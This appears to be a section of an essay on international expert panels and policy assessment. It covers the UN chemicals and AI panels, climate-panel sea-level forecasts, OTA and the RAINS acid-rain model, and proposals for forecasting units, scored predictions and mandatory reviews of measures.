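Governments have set up most international panels after the damage had occurred. In June 2025 governments meeting in Punta del Este, Uruguay, created a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, after three years of negotiation. Climate change and biodiversity already had similar panels. Any UN member state can join, and governments decide what the panel studies. Its mandate includes assessing known problems and "horizon scanning", which means looking for problems that may need attention in future. Governments held the first full session in Geneva in February 2026. Major assessments by such panels usually take several years, so it will be some time before anyone can judge its work.

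The UN General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years as individuals rather than government representatives, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The panel must publish an annual summary of the evidence without recommending particular policies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against. The panel's first report was due before an international meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

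Governments control the chemicals panel, so they may try to weaken its findings, but they will find it harder to dismiss findings they have approved. The AI panel has more freedom, but a government that opposed its creation can easily ignore it.

### Objections to expert bodies

The fear of political interference has some basis. Governments approve the international climate panel's summaries line by line, and governments with large oil industries have often argued for weaker wording. Scientists keep control of the much longer reports being summarized, so readers can check the summaries against them. Companies can also influence a panel, especially if they employ most of the experts on a chemical. Excluding those experts would lose their knowledge, and the ozone treaty's technology panel worked well with many members from industry. Disclosure of interests and a mixed membership are probably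 better safeguards than a ban on industry members.

Panels that seek consensus may also play down unlikely or poorly understood harms. In 2007 the climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists couldn't yet estimate it. The panel stated this omission, but many people quoted only the range. In its next report, in 2013, the panel included an estimate and raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres for a slightly earlier period. A panel can reduce this problem by reporting members' separate estimates, or by not requiring agreement, as OTA did. Jon Peha, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has pointed out that many legislators prefer a clear account of their options to a single agreed recommendation.

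Full climate assessments appear only every five to eight years, which is too slow for some technologies. The ozone panels can answer specific questions between their regular reports. OTA also gave briefings and testimony while its long studies were under way. Faster work risks more errors, however, because outside review takes much of the time and catches many of the mistakes.

Good advice may also make no difference. RAINS was influential because negotiators wanted a way to share out the cuts and had helped to shape the model. By contrast, nobody in Congress had to respond to OTA's ethanol study. Legislators are entitled to reject advice, but if they had to reply in writing, their replies would at least show whether they had considered it.

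How much credit a body deserves is hardest to judge when the harm doesn't happen. Sulphur dioxide emissions in the European Union fell by about 90 percent between 1990 and 2017, but many power stations would have switched from coal to gas anyway, and heavy industry in Eastern Europe collapsed after 1989. In 2005 Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared countries that had ratified the 1985 sulphur treaty with countries that had not. Those that ratified cut their emissions considerably, but the treaty had no detectable effect, because these countries were already inclined to make the cuts. The study did not cover the 1994 treaty, whose negotiators used the RAINS model. Records of those negotiations show that the model affected the targets countries discussed, but they don't show how much cleaner the air became as a result.

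It is also uncertain how severe the harm would have been without action. In the early 1980s some German scientists predicted that much of Central Europe's forest would soon die, but it survived. Cleaner air helped, but many forest scientists now think the original predictions were exaggerated.

### Proposals for new institutions

The simplest way to preserve what past studies learned is a permanent forecasting unit, which could update old studies and learn from its mistakes. The British government has run an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar since 2020, where officials estimate the chances of political and military events. Its questions mostly concern the near future, so it has the same limits as other forecasting tournaments. A unit for technology would also need people to look for effects that nobody has named, and protection from budget cuts. OTA's history shows that a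 law alone doesn't provide that protection.

A cheaper proposal is to attach a few predictions to every major measure and score them later. A legislature that attached 5 predictions to each of 20 measures a year would have 500 after five years, although many could not be scored until later. Suppose 100 of these each gave a harm a 10 percent chance, and 20 of the harms occurred. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the cases independent, 20 or more harms would occur only about once in 500 times, so the legislature would have good reason to think its forecasters underestimate such risks.

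The questions would need careful wording to isolate a measure's effect. Lark and colleagues estimate that the ethanol mandate increased the conversion of natural land by 26 percent, so about four-fifths of the conversion would have happened anyway. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted how much land farmers would plough by 2016, a total that satellite images could confirm, while being badly wrong about the mandate's effect. Officials would need two forecasts, one with the measure and one without, and a plan for estimating the measure's own effect, such as introducing it in some regions first.

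The third common proposal is mandatory review, which would require governments to return to each major measure after a fixed time and compare its results with the forecasts. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson made this comparison in 2000 for about two dozen regulations, most of them American, and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost more often than they had underestimated it. Regulators who knew this could adjust their next estimates.

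A legal requirement isn't always enough to make reviews happen on schedule. The 2007 ethanol law required the Environmental Protection Agency to report on environmental effects every three years, but the agency published its first report in 2011 and its second in 2018. Reviews are more useful if missing the deadline has a consequence, such as the measure expiring, and if someone independent writes them. They should also use criteria chosen in advance, as critics of the polio vaccine switch have proposed.

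Reviews and scored predictions work best together, because a review needs a clear forecast to assess and a prediction is useless if nobody checks it later. Neither would help much with a harm no one thought to ask about, so reviewers should also look for effects missing from the original list. They could ask people outside the responsible ministry, such as doctors, farmers and field biologists, what has changed since the measure began.

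Some researchers want to involve more fields before there is any measure to review. In *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) argue that technical projects usually bring in social scientists and humanities scholars too late to change their direction. They cite genetically modified crops, where public discussion in several regions began only after companies had settled their commercial plans. Their evidence concerns public trust more than accurate forecasting, so it doesn't show that earlier involvement would reveal more harms. Andrews makes a more modest suggestion, that inventors could write a paragraph on possible unintended consequences whenever they disclose an invention. If patent offices or universities kept these paragraphs, researchers could easily check them twenty years later.
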